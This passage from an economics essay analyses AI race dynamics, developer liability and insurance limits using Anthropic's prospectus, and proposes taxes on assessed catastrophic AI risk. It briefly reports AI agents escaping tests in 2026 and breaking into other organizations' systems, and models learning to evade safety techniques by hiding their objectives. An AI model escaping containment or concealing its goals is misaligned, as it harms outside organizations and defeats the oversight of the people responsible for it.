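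But if a country expects its rival to accelerate, it will bear the shared cost either way, so it accelerates too, as in Tan's cancellation. In both analyses, fear can keep a race from starting, but both imply that it does much less once each side is convinced that the other is racing.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find more room for restraint. They assume a 15% chance of disaster if a racing state wins and none if the winner had paused to make its system safe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

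- If disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race.
- If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same.
- If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even if the other races.

The last result holds because a state that pauses still has an 18% chance of beating a racing rival, so pausing removes 18% of the risk. For most people, extinction would surely be more than 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. But these thresholds depend on the 18% figure, which is an assumption about how much a pause slows a state down.

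Rivals would also need a way to check on each other. Tan expects monitoring to reduce the pressure to rush early in a race, because a leader that can see its rivals are far behind can take its time. Near the end, monitoring could increase that pressure, because a rival that saw it was about to lose might hurriedly release an unsafe system.

Competition law would be a further obstacle for companies, since it generally discourages rivals from agreeing to produce less. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist, suggests letting AI companies collude to slow down. One reader replied that each company would have a strong incentive to cheat on the agreement.

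### The people who decide

The same essay argues that a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone gains little by quitting, because the company will hire someone else. Another reader objected that a chief executive can shift the whole company's spending away from making AI more capable. Chief executives probably also have more reason to be afraid than the standard figures imply. Someone with billions of dollars presumably values their life at far more than $10 million and would get little pleasure from another billion.

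Hoping to benefit from AI can make developers more willing to take the risk. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, pointed out that if AI might cure ageing, an older executive could prefer a risky race to a safe delay they would not live through. Jones notes a similar result from his earlier work, in which fairly large extinction risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates.

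At least some insiders take the danger personally. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned and left the industry after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported Coxon's view that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning AI with human aims, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

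Hubinger's decision to stay doesn't show he was insincere. If his life is valued at $10 million, a 10% risk of death costs him $1 million, but resigning wouldn't remove that cost. If his resignation cut the risk by a thousandth, from 10% to 9.99%, the change would be worth $1,000 to him and $340 billion to all Americans. He may also think he lowers the risk more by staying.

Company leaders have talked about the danger too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that Amodei saw a "real danger" of civilization-level damage unless governments and others acted quickly. According to Quartz, he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that both Amodei and Musk have put the odds of disaster at 10% or more, and calculates that such odds make a mutual pause stable if disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

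Amodei has continued to build more capable models while asking for rules that would bind everyone, and other leaders joined the calls for a slowdown that autumn. People who feared the disaster but didn't think they could prevent it alone would behave this way. But a company that wanted rules to hold back its competitors might do the same, so the statements alone are weak evidence that these leaders fear the disaster.

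Acting alone would be better evidence that a developer weighs the risk to itself, and OpenAI acted alone that September when it paused training of its most advanced models and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But politics and concern for its own customers could explain those decisions, as discussed in the section on reputation.

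## Who would bear the cost of a large AI disaster?

After a disaster, the developer responsible could pay for some of the harm, and its insurers for a little more. Victims, taxpayers and people in other countries would bear the rest. How much they bore would depend mainly on the size of the loss, and also on whether the victims were customers or outsiders.

### Four kinds of accident

Trout sorts accidents by these two features and counts an accident as large if it causes more than $100 million in harm. The table gives a real case for each of his categories.

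| | Customers harmed | Outsiders harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024 a tribunal made the airline compensate him. | Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In 2025 it agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion in a settlement covering about half a million titles. |
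| Large and rare | In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. AI wasn't to blame, but a coding agent could make a similar mistake. | AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests in 2026 and entered other organizations' systems, though the damage seems to have been far below $100 million. |

The 2026 break-ins were a much milder version of Trout's example, in which a model copies itself out of a test and commits major cybercrimes.

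Many small harms can together cost more than one large accident. The book settlement came to about $3,000 a book, which is small for each copyright holder, but the total was fifteen times Trout's threshold.

Trout leaves out frequent disasters because he expects that investment in AI would collapse if engineers couldn't stop them from recurring. He also leaves out deliberate attacks, since nobody can insure against their own crimes. If someone released a pandemic engineered with an AI model's help, it would be an attack by that person, but for the model's developer it would be an accident that harmed outsiders. Trout thinks courts would be unlikely to hold any developer liable if interactions among many companies' AI agents caused a financial crash, because nobody could show whose agent was the cause.

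### What one developer could pay

Anthropic is the easiest developer to examine because it published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it had $131 billion on hand, while *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. The difference may come from investments that take longer to sell. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that only two companies other than banks, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash than Anthropic at the end of June.

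Anthropic has raised more since then. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports what investors paid in November, before expenses. Some of that money may have gone to existing shareholders, who could also sell shares in the offering. $250 billion is therefore a generous estimate of what the company now holds.

Anthropic is worth much more than its cash. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put its market value at nearly $2.2 trillion on 3 December. But victims couldn't count on collecting that sum, since a disaster might wipe out the expected profits behind it. Trout noted that the assets of AI start-ups are largely algorithms, brands and skilled staff. Such assets lose much of their value when a firm fails, and California law lets the staff leave for a rival at once.

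Anthropic has also signed contracts for computing capacity that Tully totals at $630 billion. It must pay about 70% of that, $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz put the contracts' total nearer $800 billion. Anthropic's operations brought in only $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, so the company needs to keep growing fast to meet these bills.

In a bankruptcy, those suppliers would compete with the victims. Suppose an accident did $100 billion of harm and ended Anthropic's business. If the suppliers claimed the full $441 billion, claims would total $541 billion, the company would have $250 billion to pay them, and victims would receive about $46 billion. Victims would probably receive more than that, because the suppliers could rent the capacity to someone else, which would reduce their claims. If the company survived, it could pay the victims in full.

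### A ledger for four sizes of loss

The table below uses the finances of Anthropic, one of the richest developers. It also converts each loss into an equivalent number of deaths, valuing each life at $10 million. The insurance column uses Trout's estimate that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of coverage.

| Loss | Equivalent deaths | Most the developer could pay | Most its insurers could pay | Least that others would bear |
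|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100 | All of it | All of it | Nothing |
| $100 billion | 10,000 | All of it | $20 billion | Nothing |
| $10 trillion | 1 million | $250 billion | $20 billion | $9.7 trillion |
| Human extinction | 8 billion | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |

Anthropic has already paid a bill of about the smallest size, over pirated books. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance didn't cover the whole amount.

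If a disaster caused $10 trillion in losses, the cash that Mowshowitz counted would cover about 1.3% of them, and the $250 billion would cover 2.5%. Even if the entire company were sold at its December price and the proceeds went to the victims, nearly four-fifths of the losses would remain uncovered.

Victims could also claim on their own home, business and life policies. But the $1.1 trillion of capital behind all American property and liability insurance equals only 11% of the loss. Trout roughly estimates that these insurers have promised $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover, far more than they could pay at once. Even if the disaster used up all of that capital, others would still bear more than $8.6 trillion.

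How this remainder would be divided depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a pandemic killed a million people, spread evenly across the world's population. About 40,000 of the dead would be American and 960,000 would be foreign. Foreign families could try to sue in American courts, but they would be competing for the same $250 billion.

Taxpayers would pay for some of the cost of a large AI disaster. Congress provided about $4.6 trillion in relief during the COVID-19 pandemic, mostly by borrowing, which passed much of the cost to future taxpayers. That money replaced lost income and kept businesses and hospitals running, but very little of it compensated families for deaths. The federal government offered up to $9,000 towards each funeral, less than a thousandth of the $10 million that policymakers use to value a life. Taxpayers might cover a larger part of the loss from an AI disaster if it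 was mainly economic, as in a long blackout, but victims and their families would bear nearly all of the loss if it was mainly deaths.

For extinction, the table's last column includes the developer's own staff and shareholders, whose losses would be about 0.05% of the American total by the previous section's estimate. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so most of those killed would be in countries with no say over the developer. Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. Philosophers disagree about whether that harms them, but if it does, the harm could be far larger than the harm to everyone now alive.

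The amounts for the developer and its insurers are upper limits, because neither pays unless a court finds the developer liable or the developer settles. In the earlier section on liability, victims traced the harm, sued and won only a fifth of the time. At those odds, a developer with $250 billion to lose in a $10 trillion disaster would expect to lose $50 billion, or 0.5% of the harm. Under the first section's formula, it would spend $391 million on care and leave a 1 in 500 risk of disaster. A developer that paid for all the harm would spend $921 million and leave a 1 in 100,000 risk. The extra $530 million would cut the expected harm from $20 billion to $100 million.

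### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's own description of its finances after a catastrophe is broadly consistent with the ledger. In its prospectus, the company warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have the capacity to cover the harm, as Nolan reported. It added that insurers might also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic also said its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026).

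Sellers also reported that Anthropic has given indemnities with no upper limit. These are presumably commitments to customers, such as a promise to pay if someone sues them over what Claude produced. Other AI companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, have offered to defend business customers against copyright claims. Such promises raise the developer's internalized share, because the developer in effect pays outsiders who sue the customer. The contracts that the Future of Life Institute complained about do the opposite, shifting liability onto the businesses that deploy a model. Both kinds of terms can exist in the same industry, and even in the same agreement for different harms.

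Anthropic also told investors that it might postpone, restrict or cancel a release if its tests showed a need for more work, and that this could hurt its competitive position and its relationships with customers. This is the racing problem described earlier. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down alone. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants any wider restraint to apply to the whole industry.

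Anthropic also warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human aims "may decline as a result". If that happens, the developer and any insurer would find it harder to estimate the risk.

Risk warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of what a company expects. Lawyers have reason to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders can sue over omissions. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought it still played down the danger and mentioned the risk to humanity only briefly.

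In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that the warnings, which take up about 30% of the filing, cover only what AI might cost Anthropic's shareholders. They therefore include the internalized share of the harm but leave out the external cost. His register of AI harms, compiled with the charity Oxfam, had 103 entries when he wrote. They include people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, and Kenyan workers who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic content. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills.

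Chakravorti accepts that a prospectus is written for investors, so he asks Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the costs to everyone else. He can point to the company's existing legal duties in support. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of "those materially affected by our conduct". Delaware law also requires it to report regularly on how it has served them.

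Disclosure wouldn't make Anthropic pay, though. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so it gives harmed outsiders no claim. A candid statement might help victims in an ordinary lawsuit by showing that the company knew of a danger. But Anthropic has already warned investors that its public statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation", so it has a reason to write a vague statement instead.

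### Are the largest developers judgment-proof?

Friedman proposes shared liability on the assumption that a frontier developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe it caused. Trout took a similar view in two 2024 papers, which presented judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages in full, as the main distortion of developers' incentives. Weil has made a similar argument. Trout changed his mind in his 2025 article, writing that the conclusion "came as a surprise".

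He asked whether a sudden bill of $20 billion would bankrupt each developer. He thought bankruptcy extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were each worth trillions and had assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would probably fail. He was unsure about OpenAI, which was losing billions of dollars a year and would have needed more money from investors who might have preferred to get out.

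He was less worried about Elon Musk's xAI, partly because Musk was the richest person in the world. That seems too generous, since a shareholder doesn't normally owe a company's debts, and Musk could have let it fail. (The company has since become part of SpaceX.)

Trout chose $20 billion because he wanted to know what insurance could add, and that was about the most insurers could cover. He did not claim that losses would stop there. Friedman is concerned with losses that exceed everything the responsible firm owns. The two are therefore mostly answering different questions:

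| Loss | Anthropic's highest possible share, with $250 billion | Share for a developer with $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 100% | 10% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 2% |
| $1 trillion | 25% | 0.2% |
| $10 trillion | 2.5% | 0.02% |

For the richest developers, Trout's conclusion is stronger now than when he wrote it. He valued Anthropic at about $60 billion in 2025 and thought a $20 billion bill might well bankrupt it unless it could raise more money. Anthropic now probably has about $200 billion in cash. But if the loss were $10 trillion, Friedman would be right about every company in the industry. Even under his shared liability, six developers that could each pay $250 billion would cover only 15% of the loss.

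They could still disagree about losses between roughly $250 billion and a few trillion dollars, because who pays in that range depends on whether investors would rescue a developer by buying new shares after the accident. Investors might do so if they blamed a fixable mistake, but probably not if governments responded by banning the product.

To support his view, Trout asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of an accident. He thinks not, and concludes that the race for market share and the other distortions matter more. He may be right about their behavior, but the reason might only be that they don't expect a court to take the money. If so, any other remedy that depends on a lawsuit would also change little.

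### Expecting a government rescue

A firm that expects the government to step in after a disaster has less to lose from one. Economists call this charity hazard, a form of moral hazard in which the government acts as an insurer but charges no premium. Governments find it hard to prevent because they can't credibly promise to abandon the victims or an industry the country depends on. Scott Bessent made a promise of this kind in September 2026, when he said the government would not act as a "liability shield" for AI companies.

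Trout thinks the problem requires a disaster large enough to force the government to respond and an industry that officials consider too important to lose. AI could meet both conditions. Experts warn of accidents on that scale, and he notes that American administrations of both parties have come to treat the industry as critical to the economy and national security.

The effect on care depends on what the rescue protects. Take the earlier firm with $2 billion in assets, which also expects $3 billion in future profits, and which could do $10 billion of harm:

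| What the owners expect after an accident | What they stand to lose | Care the firm buys | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue | $5 billion | $161 million | 2% |
| Even odds that the government keeps the firm in business | $3.5 billion | $125 million | 2.9% |
| The government certainly keeps the firm in business | $2 billion | $69 million | 5% |
| The government also pays all the damages | Nothing | $0 | 10% |

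In the middle two cases, victims still receive everything the firm owned at the time of the accident. But the firm becomes less careful because its owners no longer fear losing the business. That fear was their main reason for taking more care than the damages they could be made to pay would justify.

Rescuing the victims need not have this effect. If the government compensates them and then recovers the money from the firm, the owners lose as much as they would have in court. After the *Deepwater Horizon* spill, the firms responsible relied on the government's emergency response, but Trout found that they seem to have received little lasting subsidy, since they largely paid the costs themselves. This outcome depended on BP being able to pay. A government that spent $1 trillion on relief could recover only a fraction of it from any AI developer.

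A government can also rescue a company without rescuing its owners. When the United States rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80% of the company. If AI investors expected the same terms, they would still have most of their incentive to be careful. But they can't know the terms in advance, and help could come in less visible forms, such as cheap loans or generous government contracts. Anthropic may have less reason than its rivals to expect such help while it is fighting the Pentagon in court.

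The public might also respond with anger instead of help. Trout points out that a harsh regulatory backlash makes a bailout less likely, and the nuclear industry's experience after Three Mile Island suggests a backlash can be very expensive. A developer that expects a backlash has more reason to take care.

Governments that have explicitly agreed to cover disasters have had mixed results. The American terrorism insurance programme, set up after the attacks of 2001, charges insurers nothing in advance and, after an attack, roughly the same rate whatever risks they took. Trout cites evidence that this made them less careful than insurers in other rich countries. Congress phased out the government's own cover for nuclear accidents partly because of a similar concern about carelessness. But both programmes also led private companies to buy or sell more insurance than they otherwise would have,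 because a known limit on their losses made the remaining risk easier to accept.

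## How would a tax on catastrophic AI risk work?

A government that expects to help pay for an AI disaster could charge developers for the risk in advance. Developers would owe the money whether or not anything went wrong, so they would have paid even if an accident later bankrupted them or victims couldn't trace the harm to them. The size of the charge depends on the odds of disaster, which experts dispute. Suppose for now that everyone accepts one estimate.

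### The charge

The firm should pay for the harm it can be expected to cause, less whatever it already expects to pay through lawsuits, insurance premiums or lost business:

charge = p × H × (1 − s)

Here p is the chance of disaster that a new model adds, H is the harm, and s is the internalized share.

Suppose a new model adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of an event that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the harm would be $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. The deduction for what the developer already expects to pay is small for a disaster this large. The developer in the previous section, with $250 billion, expected to pay about 0.5% of such a loss, or $5 million of the expected harm. The charge is therefore about $1 billion.

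If the firm could halve the risk with $100 million of testing, doing so would cut the charge from $1 billion to $500 million. The firm would do the testing even if it cared nothing for the people it protected.

The deduction matters more for smaller accidents. Suppose the firm in the $10 billion example already expects to pay for half the harm. A tax without the deduction would make the firm bear 1.5 times the harm, so it would spend $271 million on care instead of the ideal $230 million, which would cost society about $7 million. With no tax, the firm would take too little care, which would cost society $31 million. Charging somewhat too much is therefore less costly here than not taxing, although it would also stop a few projects that are worth more than they cost.

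A tax on actual harm (an ex post charge) would have the same problem as a lawsuit, because nobody can pay $10 trillion. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a developer that can't pay more tax than it earns from sales. An ex post charge failed because the developer ignored any damage above that limit. A charge on expected harm, set beforehand (an ex ante charge), led the developer to the right decision about a full release, but not to the right amount of testing on a small group of users first.

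The government would also have to decide when firms pay the charge. If the 1-in-10,000 chance covers two years on the market, the firm could pay $500 million a year, and the rate could rise if someone found a way around the model's safeguards. A developer can't withdraw a model it has published for anyone to download, so it should pay the whole sum at once. Firms should also pay some of the charge before release, since the AI agents that broke into other organizations' systems in 2026 escaped during tests.

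### Why a flat tax doesn't reward care

Suppose the government instead taxes computing power at 50%, and the same model took $2 billion of computing to train. The firm owes $1 billion, as before, but it owes that much whether or not it tests the model.

| | No tax | Flat tax on computing | Charge on assessed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the firm without testing | $0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
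| Cost to the firm with testing | $100 million | $1.1 billion | $600 million |
| Does it test? | No | No | Yes |
| Remaining risk if it releases the model | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

If the tests themselves need a lot of computing, the flat tax makes them dearer and so discourages care slightly.

The flat tax reduces activity. If the firm expected to make $800 million from the model before paying for testing or tax, it would drop the project under the flat tax. Under the charge on risk, it would test the model, pay $600 million in total and release it. This is better because the tested model is worth $800 million to the firm and costs society $600 million.

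### What to tax

Governments can tax coal and petrol for their emissions because the carbon in a fuel predicts its emissions almost exactly. No input to AI predicts danger as well, and the measures that tax offices can check are mostly poor guides to risk.

| What the government taxes | How easy it is to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fairly easy, from chips and cloud bills | Misses small models trained on dangerous material |
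| Revenue | Easy | Misses free models and models that a firm uses only internally |
| Users | Fairly easy | Misses accidents that happen before release |
| Assessed risk | Hard | Depends on the skill and honesty of the assessors |

A tax based on training compute would make the largest developers pay the most, since compute is a reasonable guide to how capable a general model is. But a specialized biology model trained for $20 million might add as much risk as a model trained for $2 billion, and at 50% of training cost its developer would owe only $10 million. The number of users is a useful guide to the risk of misuse, since a model with twice as many users is roughly twice as likely to have a terrorist among them.

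Taxing computing power could also affect safety in ways that are hard to predict. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, so its price affects both. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of doom once AGI arrives, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size. A compute tax would therefore delay AGI, but might make it safer or more dangerous when it arrives.

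The government could charge some developers less than others. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* considers subsidies and concludes that it is usually better to subsidize the more cautious developer if its rival thinks there is almost no risk. When the two differ less, the answer is unclear, and subsidizing the less cautious one sometimes works better. (The "safety tax" in that title isn't a government charge. It means the extra cost of making an AI system safe.)

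Most AI taxes that American politicians have proposed are flat. Faivre and Cen list several, including Senator Bernie Sanders's one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, and a Virginia tax on the electricity that data centres use. They give three reasons for taxing AI: to correct harmful behaviour, to share its gains and costs more fairly, and to pay for oversight. A flat tax can serve the last two purposes well, but it does little to make any particular model safer.

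Faivre and Cen also argue that taxes are quicker to introduce than new regulation. Tax offices already know how to audit companies, and Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority in the Senate, where most other laws need 60 votes. Both advantages are stronger for a tax on something like electricity than for a charge on risk. Tax inspectors have no experience judging whether a model could help build a weapon. The Senate's simple-majority procedure also excludes provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, which might rule out the testing powers that such a charge would need.

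A sensible compromise would be to use compute to decide who pays and assessed risk to decide how much. Any developer above a compute threshold could owe a high standard charge unless an independent assessor found that its model was safer than the charge assumes. The developer would then have a reason to produce evidence of safety, and the government wouldn't have to prove danger. Models designed for biology could face a lower threshold.

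### When several firms build the same thing

Suppose one firm tests the model in the example, releases it, and pays $500 million in tax. A year later, a rival releases a model with the same abilities. A terrorist needs only one of them, so the risk depends on whichever firm was less careful. The rival owes nothing if it also tests its model, because it adds no risk. Without testing, it would raise the risk back to 1 in 10,000 and owe $500 million, so it will test. Charging each firm for the risk it adds, in order of release, gives both firms the right incentive to be careful.

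This rule makes the first firm pay everything, which discourages firms from being first. That might be welcome in a race, but it seems unfair. The first firm could object that withdrawing its model now would not reduce the risk, because the rival's model does the same thing. The rival could say the same about the first firm's model, and if the government accepted both arguments, neither would pay for a risk they created together.

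The first firm could also say that the rival would have released its model a year later anyway. If such models stay on the market for four years, the first firm could argue that it added only one year of danger and should owe a quarter of the charge. This may be true, but it is the "if I don't, somebody else will" argument again, and the rival could make it about the next firm in line. To avoid this, the government has to compare the risk with what it would be if none of the taxed firms had released such a model.

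Splitting the bill equally would be simpler but would weaken each firm's incentive to test. If five firms with equivalent models shared a $500 million charge, each would pay $100 million. If one skipped testing, the total would double to $1 billion, but that firm's share would rise by only $100 million, the same amount it saved by not testing. With a sixth firm sharing the increase, skipping the test would be cheaper. Mercury in fish poses the same problem, since each seller pays for only part of the extra harm it causes.

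Charging each firm as if it were the only one would restore the incentive to be careful, but five careful firms would then pay $2.5 billion in total for $500 million of expected harm. A careful newcomer that added no risk would face a $500 million bill and might stay out, which would protect existing firms from competition.

The best option is probably to charge each firm for the risk it adds and then make later firms repay part of what the first one paid. In the example, the careful rival would owe the first firm $250 million. A firm that skipped testing would still pay the full cost of that choice, in addition to any repayment. The repayment would discourage some newcomers, but fewer than charging each of them in full would.

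### Benefits that nobody pays for

AI may also do good that developers can't charge for. Suppose the model in the example helps scientists make vaccines faster, and so reduces by 1 in 20,000 the chance that a natural pandemic kills a million people. By the same arithmetic, that reduction is worth $500 million. A tax that counted only the harm could deter the release of a model that makes the world safer on balance.

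There is a good case for counting such benefits, but only the part for which the developer hasn't already been rewarded. A vaccine company that pays for the model rewards the developer for some of the benefit, and tax breaks for research reward some of the rest. The government should also treat risks and benefits consistently. If it won't excuse a developer because a rival would have created the same danger, it shouldn't deny credit for a cure that a rival would have produced anyway.

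Subsidizing AI's benefits directly, as Weil suggested when discussing liability, is better than discounting the tax because it preserves the developer's incentive to test. If the government subtracted $1.2 billion in benefits from the $1 billion charge, the developer would owe nothing, and testing would save it nothing. If the government instead collected the $1 billion and separately paid the developer $1.2 billion, the developer would come out ahead and would still save $500 million by testing.

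Developers could also exaggerate benefits more easily than risks, because they would all have a reason to do so and none would have a reason to object.

### What changes when every rival pays

Without a tax, a developer that skips the $100 million of testing can undercut one that doesn't. With the tax, skipping the testing adds $500 million to its tax bill, which puts it at a disadvantage instead. A developer that wants to protect strangers can then do so without losing customers. The tax also discourages racing. In Tan's model, a disaster that would hurt every rival equally doesn't discourage any of them from racing, but the tax does because a developer owes it only if it goes ahead.

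The tax doesn't remove the pressure to be first, though. Suppose launching first is worth $10 billion, and the testing takes three months. If the delay cuts a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 40%, testing costs the developer $1 billion and saves it only $500 million in tax, so both it and its rival skip the testing. Testing would have spared society $500 million of expected harm, and the delay would have cost society only about $240 million, because someone would still have launched three months later.

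Doubling the rate would make the two choices about equal, but it would also overcharge firms that weren't racing. Adding a minimum testing period for everyone would work better. Neither developer would then lose its place by waiting, and the tax would still reward extra care.

### Countries that stay out

An untaxed foreign rival could undo much of the tax's benefit, depending on the kind of risk. A country that taxes its developers reduces the risk of accidents inside their laboratories whatever other countries do. But if the danger comes from terrorists using whichever model has the weakest safeguards, a single untaxed developer can bring the risk back to 1 in 10,000.

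Governments also have too little reason to set a high tax. If a million deaths were spread evenly across the world, about 40,000 would be American, and a US government that counted only those would set the charge at $40 million instead of $1 billion. Testing would then save the developer $20 million in tax and cost $100 million, so the developer wouldn't test. A country with a smaller population would have even less reason to charge.

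The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may think safety measures slow their own progress, particularly if they think other countries aren't taking similar steps. Guerreiro and colleagues model only one country, and point to Lian and Schaab (2026) on how competition between countries shapes their incentives to regulate.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a regulator that developers would join voluntarily and that would charge them for risk. The paper acknowledges that national AI programmes could bypass the regulator, much as governments have resisted climate agreements. It argues that little would be lost between the United States and China, since they aren't cooperating anyway. But this also means the proposal would do little about their rivalry. Even within one country, according to the paper, government money or protection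 from lawsuits could lead companies to ignore the regulator.

Companies might also move to avoid the tax. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, cites evidence that innovative firms tend to move to countries with lower taxes. It favors taxing AI where people use it, so that companies can't avoid the tax by moving their headquarters. A tax on catastrophic risk could similarly apply to every developer that sells in a country, wherever it trained its models. In the United States, that would cover foreign companies that want American customers. It would miss a foreign developer that gave its model away or sold it only in its own country, and a pandemic started with that model could still reach the United States.

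Another option is to refund the tax to developers. In the example, a careful developer pays $100 million for testing and $500 million in tax, so the tax accounts for five-sixths of its disadvantage against an untaxed rival. Since 1992, Sweden has charged large power and heating plants for nitrogen oxide pollution and returned the money to them in proportion to the energy they produce. Under a similar scheme, two careful AI developers of equal size would each get their $500 million back and be only $100 million worse off than a foreign rival. Testing would still be worth its cost, but it would save each developer $250 million instead of $500 million, because a developer that skipped it would get back half of its own extra tax. Developers would also stop paying for the risk that remained after testing, so they would release too many models.

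### Rewards instead of charges

In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel avoid the problem of foreign rivals by relying mainly on tax breaks. They argue that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe, and that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making other research unprofitable. They propose a credit for safety research, incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products, and a rule for taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers and using the money for public safety work.

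In the price example earlier, buyers chose an unsafe product at 10 over a safe one at 11 because the harm fell on outsiders. If the consumer incentive gave buyers of the safe version a credit of more than 1, that version would be cheaper, and competition would favour the product that protects outsiders. But the benefit depends on what a product must do to be certified as safe. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) gives reducing bias and protecting data as examples of what a certificate might cover, and these mostly protect users and the people a system makes decisions about. A certificate would do little to prevent a pandemic unless it covered the risk of the system helping a terrorist cause one.

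A research credit rewards spending regardless of results. A company that spends $100 million on testing that halves the risk gets the same credit as one whose $100 million of testing changes nothing, and both have a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety research. Arbel recognizes this danger and suggests that tax authorities require detailed records and use industry benchmarks. Even so, a credit can't make a developer give up a dangerous project, since it makes every project cheaper. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's penalties would help discourage such projects, but would also bring back some of the disadvantage against foreign rivals.

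### Government as the insurer of last resort

In one of his 2024 papers, Trout proposed that the government insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers, require them to buy this cover, and charge each a premium based on its risk. He would spend the premiums on safety research. The premium for the disaster in the example would be $1 billion, the same as the tax. Unlike with the tax, victims would have a right to payment, and the government would be charging for help it might otherwise have to give for free.

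Government insurance should cover only the losses that the developer can't pay itself. If the developer had to pay the first $250 billion, the government would insure the other $9.75 trillion for $975 million, and the developer would still have a lot to lose. If the government covered everything, the developer's only reason to be careful would be the premium, so any error in matching the premium to the developer's level of care would matter more. The American terrorism insurance programme shows how easily a government can get this wrong.

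The promise to pay would also become less believable as the disaster grew. A $10 trillion payout is about a third of what the United States produces in a year. After human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate, so a premium for that risk would simply be a tax. If each life is valued at $10 million, extinction would do $80 quadrillion of harm. A developer whose model added a 1-in-10-million chance of extinction would owe $8 billion. If the model added a 1-in-10,000 chance, the charge would be $8 trillion, which no developer could pay, so the tax would work as a ban.

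### How much should society spend?

A charge on risk leaves each developer to decide how much to spend on safety. Jones instead calculated how much the whole country should spend. He treats the population as one person who lives through ten dangerous years and faces a single risk of death at the end. Each year this person can consume income or spend it on lowering the risk. Jones uses the same kind of curve as the first section's formula, but he adds a part of the risk that spending cannot remove.

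In Jones's main case, half of a 1% risk is avoidable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. A typical American's remaining life ten years from now is worth roughly 120 years of consumption today, so removing all of the avoidable risk is worth about 0.5% × 120, or 60% of one year's income. After allowing for how well the spending works, Jones gets 15.8% of GDP a year, which was rounded to 16% earlier. That spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

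| Change to the main case | Best spending each year, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Each life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

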